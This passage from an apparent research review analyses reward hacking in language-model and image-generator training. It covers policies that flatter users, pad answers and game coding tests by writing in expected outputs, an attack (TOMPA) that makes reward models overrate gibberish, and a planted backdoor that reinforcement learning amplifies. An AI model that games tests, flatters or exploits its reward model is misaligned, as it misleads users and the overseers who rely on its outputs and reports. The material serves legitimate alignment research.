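A separate group has tested Adv-RM against specific exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its summaries were, and how often it gamed coding tests, for example by writing in the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy:

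| | Starting policy | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Average of several reward models | Adv-RM retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 198 |
| Gaming coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% |

Compared with ordinary PPO, Adv-RM retraining removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy, 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in test gaming. None of these behaviors appears in Adv-RM's objective, so the reductions support the idea of a common cause. But averaging several reward models did nearly as well, as we would expect if both methods mostly remove quirks of individual reward models and leave the biases that all of them share. Beigi and colleagues also attribute the remaining exploits to errors that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

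They also built an attacker of their own, called the Hacker. It trains against a frozen reward model and a detector, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(x,y)\big]-\beta_H\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{Hacker}\,\|\,\text{starting policy})$$

The Hacker earns reward for high-scoring text that the detector accepts. No term in its objective directly rewards low quality. The KL penalty keeps the text plausible, and Beigi and colleagues included it because they expected the Hacker to find degenerate text with high scores without it.

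Retraining a reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced all three exploits more than Adv-RM retraining did, lowering sycophancy to 43.1%, length to 184 tokens and test gaming to 32.3%. An attacker that stays close to ordinary language apparently finds errors more like the ones that ordinary policies exploit. The errors that Adv-RM finds probably do overlap with those behind ordinary exploits, but only partly.

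The detector can also be used to look for a common cause. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good responses and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The detector's average scores were 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about quality that its score did not reflect.

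Detectors trained on sycophancy could also recognize padding, and the reverse, with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 for pairs that included test gaming. So flattery and padding seem to affect the reward model in similar ways, while test gaming is mostly a separate problem. But policies can carry habits from test gaming to flattery. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on coding rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its training never rewarded flattery. This increase is evidence about how policies generalize rather than about the reward model's errors.

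### Scrambling the policy's output

Zhang and colleagues left the objective alone and changed what the reward model reads. Normally, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits the text into tokens from the reward model's own vocabulary. In their attack, called TOMPA (for "token mapping perturbation attack"), a fixed mapping $\Phi$ converts each policy token directly into a reward model token. The reward for an output $o$ becomes

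$$\tilde R(x,o)=R\big(x,\Phi(o)\big)$$

One version of the mapping keeps each token's number and looks it up in the reward model's vocabulary, so a fluent answer from the policy reaches the reward model as nonsense. The other version shuffles the vocabulary at random, except for certain special tokens. Both mappings stay the same throughout training, so the policy can learn which of its tokens raise the score.

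The policy then trains with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, at a standard learning rate. Unlike Adv-RM, TOMPA doesn't use a second reward model or give reward for low quality. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork. The one based on Llama ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and the one based on Qwen ranked sixth. The table shows average scores on 100 new prompts.

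| Responses | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained policy, same token numbers | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

Against the Llama-based model, the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answers rose from 1.1% to 100% with the shuffled vocabulary and reached 98.0% with the same token numbers. The smaller of the two leads over GPT-5 was about 16 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size predicts that only about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer.

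The outputs are gibberish. Those that scored well on the Qwen-based model mix fragments of several languages with pieces of code such as "assertNotNull", with many repetitions. Those that scored well on the Llama-based model consist mostly of reserved tokens, which are placeholders in the vocabulary that don't normally occur in text. The mapping may be partly responsible for the placeholders. The Qwen policy has a larger vocabulary than the Llama-based reward model, so the software converted every token number that was too high into the last token in the reward model's vocabulary. The attack also worked with the shuffled vocabulary, which doesn't have this problem.

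The Qwen results also show that success didn't depend on one particular mapping. The share of responses that outscored GPT-5's was 97.9% with the same token numbers and 92.9% (743 of 800) with the shuffled vocabulary. In the shuffled case, at least one of the eight responses succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts. The lead was sometimes small. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the reward model gave the gibberish 15.56 and GPT-5's story 14.38, which amounts to predicting that 76% of people would prefer the gibberish.

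By the four tests used so far, this gibberish is much closer to an adversarial image than padding or flattery is. No reader would mistake it for an answer, and the gap between its score and its quality is very large. It also works on almost any prompt, like a universal perturbation. Against the Llama-based model with the same token numbers, the worst of eight responses to a prompt scored +32.16 on average and the best +35.01. The evidence on transfer is less direct, but the policies learned different patterns for the two reward models, and for the same reward model under different mappings. The Qwen-based model must therefore badly overrate at least two kinds of gibberish.

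### A gradual climb, then a jump in length

Random tokens score low, so the reward models don't overrate gibberish in general. High-scoring gibberish is rare, like the pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described, and a policy has to search for it.

At the start of training, the mapped outputs scored about −17 on the Llama-based reward model and −15 on the Qwen-based one, which is worse than random tokens. Against the Llama-based model, the average rose slowly for about 500 steps and then quickly, passing the score of GPT-5's answers within 1,500 steps. Ordinary policy updates were enough to get from very low-scoring text to high-scoring strings, so those strings weren't completely isolated.

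However, the finished outputs are fragile. When Zhang and colleagues cut them off at intervals of 256 tokens, outputs shorter than about 1,024 tokens got low or negative scores. On the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens scored about +7 and the full 2,048 scored more than +30, so the last eighth of the output accounted for most of the score.

The researchers conclude that these token patterns trigger extreme scores only when the sequence is long enough, whereas ordinary length bias raises the score steadily as a response gets longer. But the ending may matter more than the length. The policy trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens and received a score only for the complete output, so it could have learned an ending that works in that position, and cutting the output short removes the ending first. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning or middle instead would help separate the two explanations.

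### The missing run without the mapping

The shuffled vocabulary makes it clear what TOMPA changes. A shuffle pairs every token with exactly one other token, so the policy can still send the reward model any sequence it could have sent before. The reward model is the same, and so is the highest score that any sequence can get. What changes is how likely each sequence is at the start of training. If $z$ is the sequence that the reward model reads, its base probability becomes

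$$\tilde\pi_0(z\mid x)=\pi_0\big(\Phi^{-1}(z)\mid x\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ undoes the shuffle. Fluent answers, which used to be likely, become extremely unlikely, and some kinds of gibberish become likely. The mapping changes where the policy's search for errors in the reward model starts, without adding new errors.

In principle, the policy could also have earned a good score by learning the code and writing answers that turned into sensible text after the shuffle, but it would have had to relearn how to write. It found gibberish instead, and on the Llama-based model the gibberish scored far higher than GPT-5's answers.

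TOMPA therefore rules out two explanations for why ordinary exploits are usually readable: that reward models have no high-scoring gibberish, and that reinforcement learning can't find it without gradients from the reward model. It doesn't show that the mapping made the difference, because Zhang and colleagues compare the attack with GPT-5's answers and random tokens but not with the same training without the mapping. Their runs also had no KL penalty, lasted about 1,500 steps and allowed long outputs. If training with these settings but no mapping also produced gibberish, the mapping would matter much less than it seems to, whereas padded prose would make the mapping the likely cause.

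A run without the shuffle would be simple to do for one of the Qwen experiments, in which the policy and the reward model are both based on Qwen3-8B, because it would be an ordinary training run. Zhang and colleagues instead contrast the gibberish their policies produced with the readable exploits in earlier work, which used other reward models and, in many cases, a KL penalty.

For now, the nearest substitute is the training by Liu and colleagues. They also used GRPO without a KL penalty, with the same learning rate, 2,048-token limit and eight responses per prompt, and trained for up to 1,200 steps. One of their starting policies was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used to attack the Qwen-based reward model. Trained without a mapping, it learned a deceptive strategy but kept writing readable text. The match is inexact because the judge in that run wrote out its reasoning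 before giving a score from 0 to 9, while TOMPA's targets give a score directly and have no such upper limit.

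## Image generators trained against a fixed scorer

In the text experiments, input searches could use the reward model's gradient and policy training could change the policy's weights, but no optimizer did both. Training an image generator can do both. Because pixels are continuous, the scorer's gradient can pass through the image to the generator's weights. If trained policies write readable exploits mainly because they lack the gradient, image generators that receive it should learn something closer to adversarial noise.

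Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise $x_T$ and gradually remove it, typically over 50 steps, to produce an image $x_0$ that fits the prompt $c$. A scorer then rates the image. Many scorers build on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to measure how well an image matches text. Some, such as HPSv2 and PickScore, were also trained on people's choices between pairs of images, much like the reward models in RLHF.

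### Editing pixels

Scorers of this kind have adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (2017) shows that changes people can't see can raise or lower a photograph's score from a network that rates beauty. Lowering the score was easier than raising it. *FuseDream* (2021) describes the same attack on CLIP, where an almost identical picture received a much higher score.

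Putting a generator between the optimizer and the pixels doesn't always prevent this. In another *FuseDream* experiment, the optimizer adjusted the input of a frozen image generator to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. The CLIP score rose, but the picture still showed the dog. Averaging the score over randomly altered copies of the image solved the problem in both experiments, so these errors didn't survive random changes to the image.

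### Training from scores alone

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action. The generator draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution around its prediction, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate. Reinforcement learning then works much as it does for text:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

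The generator receives one number per image and no gradient from the scorer. Black and colleagues applied this method, called DDPO, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards.

One reward used LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, to describe each image, then measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number as a word in the picture. One sample has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. This is the visual counterpart of a readable exploit, because anyone can count the turtles and guess what the writing is for. Black and colleagues identify it as a typographic attack, a known attack in which written words mislead a network about what a picture shows.

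*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes the same exploit in a very different generator, a model that writes code for drawings. The model learned to print the entire prompt across the picture, which raised its CLIP-based scores. It could use a text command and copied the prompt exactly, whereas the diffusion model misspelled its words. The scorers had a similar weakness, and each generator exploited it in a form it could already produce. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models still encourage garbled text that nobody requested, and adds a separate penalty for it.

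When Black and colleagues trained an image generator to score highly on the LAION aesthetics predictor, the generator shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and its highest-rated images were mostly artworks, so this exploit resembles padding in that it takes a real preference too far.

When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the generator's images eventually lost all recognizable content and became high-frequency noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the scorer measured these images correctly. But the run still shows that training on scores alone can take a generator all the way to noise, at least when each small step toward noise earns a little more reward.

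Black and colleagues took most of their samples from the last checkpoint before quality began to decline, so their paper shows less about how badly the aesthetic runs could have ended. Later studies trained for longer or looked for exploits deliberately. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator late in training added people to scenes that didn't call for them and drifted toward animation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that human-preference rewards led to recurring styles, colors and templates, while automatically checkable rewards led to missing backgrounds and repeated structures. A KL penalty mainly delayed these exploits, since runs with and without it looked alike once they reached similar rewards.

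Training from scores can also produce artifacts that look more like pixel noise. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows images from one such method covered in horizontal and vertical stripes, and attributes them to clipping that failed to limit the generator's updates. Another possible cause is the randomness that reinforcement learning adds to the denoising steps. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), some researchers trace reward hacking to the way the generator samples its images. If a scorer rewards leftover noise as if it were fine texture, training will reinforce the noise.

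### Passing the gradient into the weights

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained the generator with the scorer's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights is

$$\nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r(x_0,c)$$

The last factor is the pixel gradient that an attacker would use, and the other converts it into changes to the weights. The same weights are used for every prompt and every sample of starting noise, so the generator can follow the pixel gradient only in ways that its weights allow. DRaFT trains a small set of added weights and works best when it follows the gradient back through only the last few denoising steps. It raised LAION aesthetics scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

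The images improved at first, then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues see this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it would happen with any reward, because a generator trained to maximize its average score does best by producing only the highest-scoring image. That image could be a good one, so a loss of variety is not evidence of adversarial examples.

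In another experiment, Clark and colleagues tried to fool a classifier. They prompted the generator for animals such as a mouse, a dog and a bear, and rewarded it when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labeled the pictures as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the classifier's known reliance on texture. The generator didn't learn to add imperceptible noise, even though it was trained with the classifier's gradient and the objective explicitly called for adversarial examples. The evidence is a few samples, but they show that an optimizer with full gradient access can still find an error that people can see and understand.

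### A comparison on the same scorer

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods against ImageReward, a scorer trained on about 137,000 human comparisons. DRaFT and ReFL, an earlier method, used ImageReward's gradient, while the researchers' own reinforcement learning method used only its scores. The table gives results on prompts from real users, with ranks among five training methods.

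| Method | Uses the gradient? | ImageReward score | LAION aesthetics score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL scored by far the highest on the scorer it trained against, but people ranked it fourth. DRaFT and reinforcement learning reached similar ImageReward scores, but DRaFT's aesthetics score fell below the starting model's, while reinforcement learning's rose. On a second set of prompts, DRaFT's aesthetics score was level with the starting model's. The two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise.

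Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggest that direct access to the gradient makes a generator more prone to reward hacking, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) makes the same claim. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the reinforcement learning run also included the generator's original training loss on ordinary images to prevent overoptimization. That loss may account for some of the difference.

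Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, go further and describe reward hacking by gradient-trained generators as a form of adversarial attack. They measure how far a small change to an image can lower its score:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a change to the pixels and $\rho$ limits its size. An image on a narrow spike in the score has a high sharpness, $S$. During training against HPSv2, sharpness was negatively correlated with ratings from PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All of these quantities change as training continues, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness causes the lower ratings.

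Kim and Sim also trained generators against a flattened scorer, which approximately replaces each score with the lowest score nearby. With one gradient method, this raised the ImageReward rating from 0.03 to 0.53, but it also raised the score on a version of HPSv2 itself, from 24.9 to 32.0. If ordinary training had been getting its score from narrow spikes, flattening them should have lowered that score. The flattened scorer may be easier to optimize, which could explain part of the benefit. Their test with human raters had 17 participants, which they acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions.

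### The pull of the starting generator

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept the gradient and varied how strongly training held a video generator to real videos. Its scorer scores latents, the compressed representation that a decoder turns into pictures. With nothing holding the generator to real videos, its output blurred around step 15, developed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

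In the other run, an added loss required the generator to keep modeling real videos. Over 1,000 steps, image quality fell only from 67.9 to 64.2, but a measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8. By step 500, the scorer rated the generator's output above real videos, at 0.753 against 0.554. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists motionless clips among the known exploits of visual generators, along with blank images and blurry frames.

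Both of Su and colleagues' runs used the gradient, but only the unanchored one ended up producing grids. The scorer shares layers with the generator, so training could also have changed how the scorer rated videos. In the anchored run, though, the scorer's average rating of real videos barely changed.

Training without the scorer's gradient doesn't reliably prevent noise either. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 without that gradient, and Clark and colleagues trained the same model with it. When rewarded for images that were hard to compress, both generators lost recognizable content to similar high-frequency texture.

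Some style exploits don't require training the generator's weights. *MIRA* (2025) describes a setting in which an optimizer adjusts only the starting noise of a frozen generator. The images are still often oversaturated, high-contrast or unnatural. The original generator could already produce such images, although it rarely did.

The gradient therefore seems to mainly affect how quickly a generator overoptimizes and how much fine noise enters its images. The form of the exploit depends more on what the scorer rewards and how closely the generator stays to its prior. A generator held only weakly to its prior can produce grids or stripes with or without the gradient.

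### From pixels to tokens

This applies only partly to language models, because images can turn into noise gradually. Each denoising step in DDPO adds a small random variation, and training can reinforce whichever variations score slightly higher. A language model can only swap whole tokens, so training from scores alone is more likely to turn images into noise than text into gibberish.

Discrete tokens also make the gradient less useful, as they did in input search. Su and colleagues give continuous output as one reason their video generator overoptimized so quickly. *Wan-R1* (2026), in which a vision-language model judged videos of maze solutions, also attributes reward hacking to continuous output and adds that text is easier to verify. That is true of math problems with known answers, but not of most requests in RLHF.

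Another difference, though, may make image generators less likely than language models to find adversarial examples. An image generator's output usually passes through a decoder before it reaches the scorer, and the decoder may keep the generator from producing the precise pixel patterns that an attacker could use. A language model's tokens usually reach the reward model as ordinary text, without a similar step that would smooth out an odd string. A closer test for text would be to train a language model with the reward model's gradient, perhaps by blending tokens as Tiwari and colleagues did in their input search.

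Janus-Pro is the image generator most like a language model, as it generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained it from scores alone for about 3,000 steps. A human-preference scorer led to oversaturated colors, and an object detector led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. With every scorer, some pictures had duplicated limbs or merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

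The scorers may fail to penalize these structural errors rather than reward them. Hong and colleagues tested the human-preference scorer on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such errors. It scored the image without them higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Training against that scorer also raised Janus-Pro's realism rating on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45, so some of the errors were probably present before training. None of the exploits Hong and colleagues describe resembles pixel noise. This fits the idea that discrete tokens keep a policy's output recognizable, but each Janus-Pro token represents a whole patch of the image, so the model may have had little ability to produce fine noise.

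## Why ordinary training usually stops at readable exploits

At least two highly ranked reward models badly overrate certain kinds of gibberish, and the TOMPA attack showed that ordinary policy updates can find it. Yet most policies trained against a reward model end up producing padding, flattery or heavy formatting. There are five plausible reasons. Training starts from fluent text and reinforces only what the policy samples. A KL penalty discourages moving far from that text. The policy learns from the reward model's score, without access to its gradient. It uses the same weights for every prompt, which favors tricks that work on many prompts. Finally, most training runs are short.

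Each reason can be undercut by a run that produced gibberish even though its condition held, because the condition then isn't enough to prevent gibberish. Readable exploits that appear without the condition can also count against the reason, since the condition isn't needed to explain them.

| Proposed reason | Did it hold in TOMPA? | Do readable exploits appear without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent starting text | No | Partly: a token search that began with a row of x's found a garbled greeting card |
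| KL penalty | No | Yes: the policies of Liu and colleagues wrote readable, deceptive text |
| Scores but no gradient | Yes | Yes: the gradient-based token search of Tiwari and colleagues found mostly connectives |
| Shared weights | Yes | Yes: a search on one prompt found "LOVE" between asterisks |
| Short training | Roughly: training lasted about 1,500 steps | Unclear: the policies of Liu and colleagues stayed readable, but trained for at most 1,200 steps |

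TOMPA's policies produced gibberish even though they learned from scores alone and used one set of weights for 10,000 prompts, so neither condition prevents it. Both may still affect how quickly a policy finds it.

### Learning from scores alone

A single score covers a response of up to 2,048 tokens, so one update can't separate the tokens responsible for the score from the rest. GRPO also discards most of the information about how far a response outscored the others, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6. A response that outscores seven tied responses by 26 points gets the same advantage as one that outscores them by 1 point. Gibberish therefore gets little extra reinforcement when the reward model overrates it by a huge margin instead of a small one.

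Both effects slow the search without ruling out any part of the search space. This fits the evidence from image generators, where the scorer's gradient mainly changed how fast a generator overoptimized and how much fine noise it produced. If missing gradients matter for text, it is probably because they leave a typical run too short to find adversarial examples.

### What shared weights select for

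A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training favors tricks that raise the score on many prompts over a string that works on one. This helps explain why exploits are habits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines this kind of effect in general, looking at which training pressures make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments.

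One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high score and acts on its conclusion. Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a reward model, and either can occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing program that collected reward by spinning its boat, although it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might consider cheating on a coding test but solve the problem properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating. Applying the framework to padding or gibberish therefore stretches a framework about patterns of reasoning to cover patterns of text.

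The essay *Physics of RL* analyzes a simpler mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which skills and habits learned in one environment partly carry over to similar ones. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. A greater variety of environments can therefore make up for a low starting probability, as long as the strategy has an advantage on average and transfers well.

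Shared weights select for exploits that work on many prompts, and these can be unreadable gibberish as well as readable padding. TOMPA's gibberish beat GPT-5's answers on almost every new prompt, so varied training should favor that kind of strategy.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from model weights in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They reduced the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix to its largest rank-1 component, the simplest kind of change a matrix can undergo. These components alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. If training against a reward model also works mostly through a few simple changes, it should produce broad habits, but the result concerns reasoning tasks and doesn't show what kind of habits those would be.

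### How the KL penalty makes gibberish a losing strategy

A KL penalty can do something that slow feedback can't, which is to make gibberish a poor choice even for a policy that trains forever. To see when it does, take a single prompt and write the penalized objective as a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

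$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting the constants into $Z$ gives the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret training with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update. The starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. In their view, this is why the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety.

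Now suppose that a set of exploits $E$ scores $\Delta$ points above everything else the starting policy writes. In the best policy, the odds of an exploit are

$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{1-\pi^*(E)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{1-\pi_0(E)}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

For a rare exploit, the odds exceed 1 only if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}>-\log\pi_0(E)$$

An exploit can dominate only if its reward advantage over ordinary outputs, divided by the penalty per nat of KL divergence, exceeds the negative natural log of its probability under the base model. This threshold grows only logarithmically as the exploit becomes rarer. But a long string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every unlikely token raises the threshold.

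### An illustrative calculation

TOMPA's gibberish scored 26.3 points higher on average than GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model with a shuffled vocabulary. The costs below are assumptions to illustrate the formula.

If the gibberish is 2,048 tokens without any pattern, and the starting policy gives each token a probability of about one in 22,000, then each token has a surprisal (negative log probability) of 10 nats and the whole string has a surprisal of 20,480 nats. If the gibberish is instead a fragment of 50 such tokens repeated to the end, the first copy has a surprisal of 500 nats. Language models readily continue a repetition once it has begun, so we assume 0.1 nats for each of the remaining 1,998 tokens, or about 200 nats in total. For comparison, the last row shows a hypothetical padding habit with a modest lead.

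| Illustrative exploit | Lead (points) | Cost (nats) | Can dominate if $\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternless gibberish | 26.3 | 20,480 | 0.0013 |
| Repeated fragment | 26.3 | 700 | 0.038 |
| Padding | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

Padding can withstand a stronger penalty than the other exploits, although its lead is less than a tenth as large. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, and none of these exploits could dominate at that strength. A penalty of 0.01 was enough for their ensembles, and at that strength the repeated fragment could dominate but the patternless string couldn't. This comparison is rough because their reward models differ from TOMPA's target.

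The calculation would explain why, when policies do reach degenerate text, it is repetitive. Yang and colleagues' overtrained policy ended up repeating "quality" and "integrity" in a loop. Korbak and colleagues list more frequent repetition among the usual signs of collapse and cite cases of such degeneration in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code.

TOMPA's outputs were repetitive too, although it had no KL penalty. But a low base probability also makes a string hard to sample, and repeating a fragment adds little to that difficulty. Shuffling the vocabulary doesn't change this, because it replaces every copy of a token with the same new token, so a repeated fragment stays repeated.

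The thresholds depend on several simplifications. The figure of 20,480 nats is for one exact string, but many strings might score equally well, and their probabilities add up. If 1,000 equally likely tokens worked equally well at each position, the figure would fall to about 3.1 nats per token and the threshold would rise to about 0.004. The lead could also be smaller than 26.3 points. As $\beta$ falls, the best policy puts more weight on the highest-scoring readable responses, including readable exploits, and these may outscore GPT-5's answers. If they scored 10 points higher, the gibberish thresholds would drop by more than a third.

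The training algorithm also matters, because the formula assumes the raw scores used in the objective above, while GRPO weighs the KL penalty against normalized advantages. Suppose half of a group's responses are the repeated fragment and the other half are ordinary answers that all score the same. The fragment's advantage is +1 and the ordinary answers' is −1, whether the fragment leads by 26 points or 1. If the fragment's KL divergence is 700 nats, it can spread beyond half of the responses only when $\beta$ is below roughly $2/700$, or 0.003. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 would therefore rule out the repeated fragment in GRPO but not in an algorithm that uses raw scores.

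### Where the penalty falls short

However, a KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' policies stayed readable without one, and Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs declined smoothly instead of collapsing.

The penalty also measures distance from the starting policy, not distance from the text on which the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second distance in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a reward model that also predicts the next token in its training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this prediction ruled out. The share of unsupported responses rose during reinforcement learning.

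Dai and colleagues then paired responses from training with ones from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold reward models scored the same one higher. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the responses were supported and 58.10% when they were unsupported. So ordinary training does take a policy beyond the reward model's data, where the reward model is much less reliable. But if most unsupported responses had been adversarial examples, which a reward model confidently gets wrong, agreement should have fallen well below 50%. A policy can apparently go far beyond the training data without finding adversarial examples.

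Without a penalty, the theory offers no protection against gibberish. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best unpenalized policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. This holds even if training explores perfectly, by sampling uniformly from every possible string. If a reward model scores some gibberish above every readable response, the best policy writes gibberish. So when an unpenalized policy stays readable against such a reward model, training must not have reached the best policy.

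### Training reinforces what the policy samples

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a simple way to see why readable exploits have a head start. They track how common a trait is during training, where a trait can be any property of a response, such as agreeing with the user. Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is

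$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Biologists call this the selection term of the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. If a share $p$ of responses show the trait and the update makes them $w$ times as likely on average, the covariance is $p(w-1)$. If an update makes such responses 5% more likely, a trait found in 20% of responses gains 1 percentage point, while a trait found in one response in a billion rises to only 1.05 in a billion.

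Soubki and colleagues rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt also contained a suggested answer, but the reward didn't depend on whether the model followed it. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model learned within 100 updates to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A model trained on human text already follows suggestions some of the time, so updates could reinforce this behavior from the start.

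The same researchers studied a small artificial policy with 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. In that policy, even a useful trait could not spread unless some response already displayed it. A language model, however, gives every string some probability and uses the same weights for all of them, so an update can raise the probability of text that was never sampled. For example, when Beigi and colleagues trained an attacker only on coding, it also became more sycophantic. Training can therefore reach new text in stages, as it presumably did with "thoght wise", but only if the intermediate text scores above average.

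The main obstacle to learning gibberish may be that a policy that already writes good answers would first have to produce broken text that scores worse, and each update would push it back. On the Llama-based reward model, random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and even TOMPA's successful gibberish scored below them once Zhang and colleagues cut it short. TOMPA's policies avoided this problem because, with the shuffled vocabulary, their outputs scored −18.15 before training, so even slightly better gibberish was an improvement. The shuffling made gibberish easy to sample and also removed the better-scoring text that training would otherwise have favored.

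Adv-RM supports this reading. Its attacker started from fluent text and used no mapping, yet it learned to put nonsense in the middle of long responses. The attacker was rewarded for low quality, so producing partly broken text no longer reduced its reward.

A strange strategy is also easy to learn if it starts out frequent enough. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Yiming Zhang (2026) planted a habit in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 of calling an outside tool that an attacker controlled and that could always supply the right answer. The attack worked at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, and 40% to 98% of the time afterward on inputs like those in training. The training data, reward and procedure were unmodified. At a rate of 0.2%, a batch of 512 responses contains about one example, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to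 reinforce the habit.

A policy that starts out fluent can still end up writing gibberish. The math policy of Huang, Zeng and colleagues did so without any mapping, but its verifier accepted many kinds of junk, and its yes-or-no reward gave readable wrong answers no advantage over junk.

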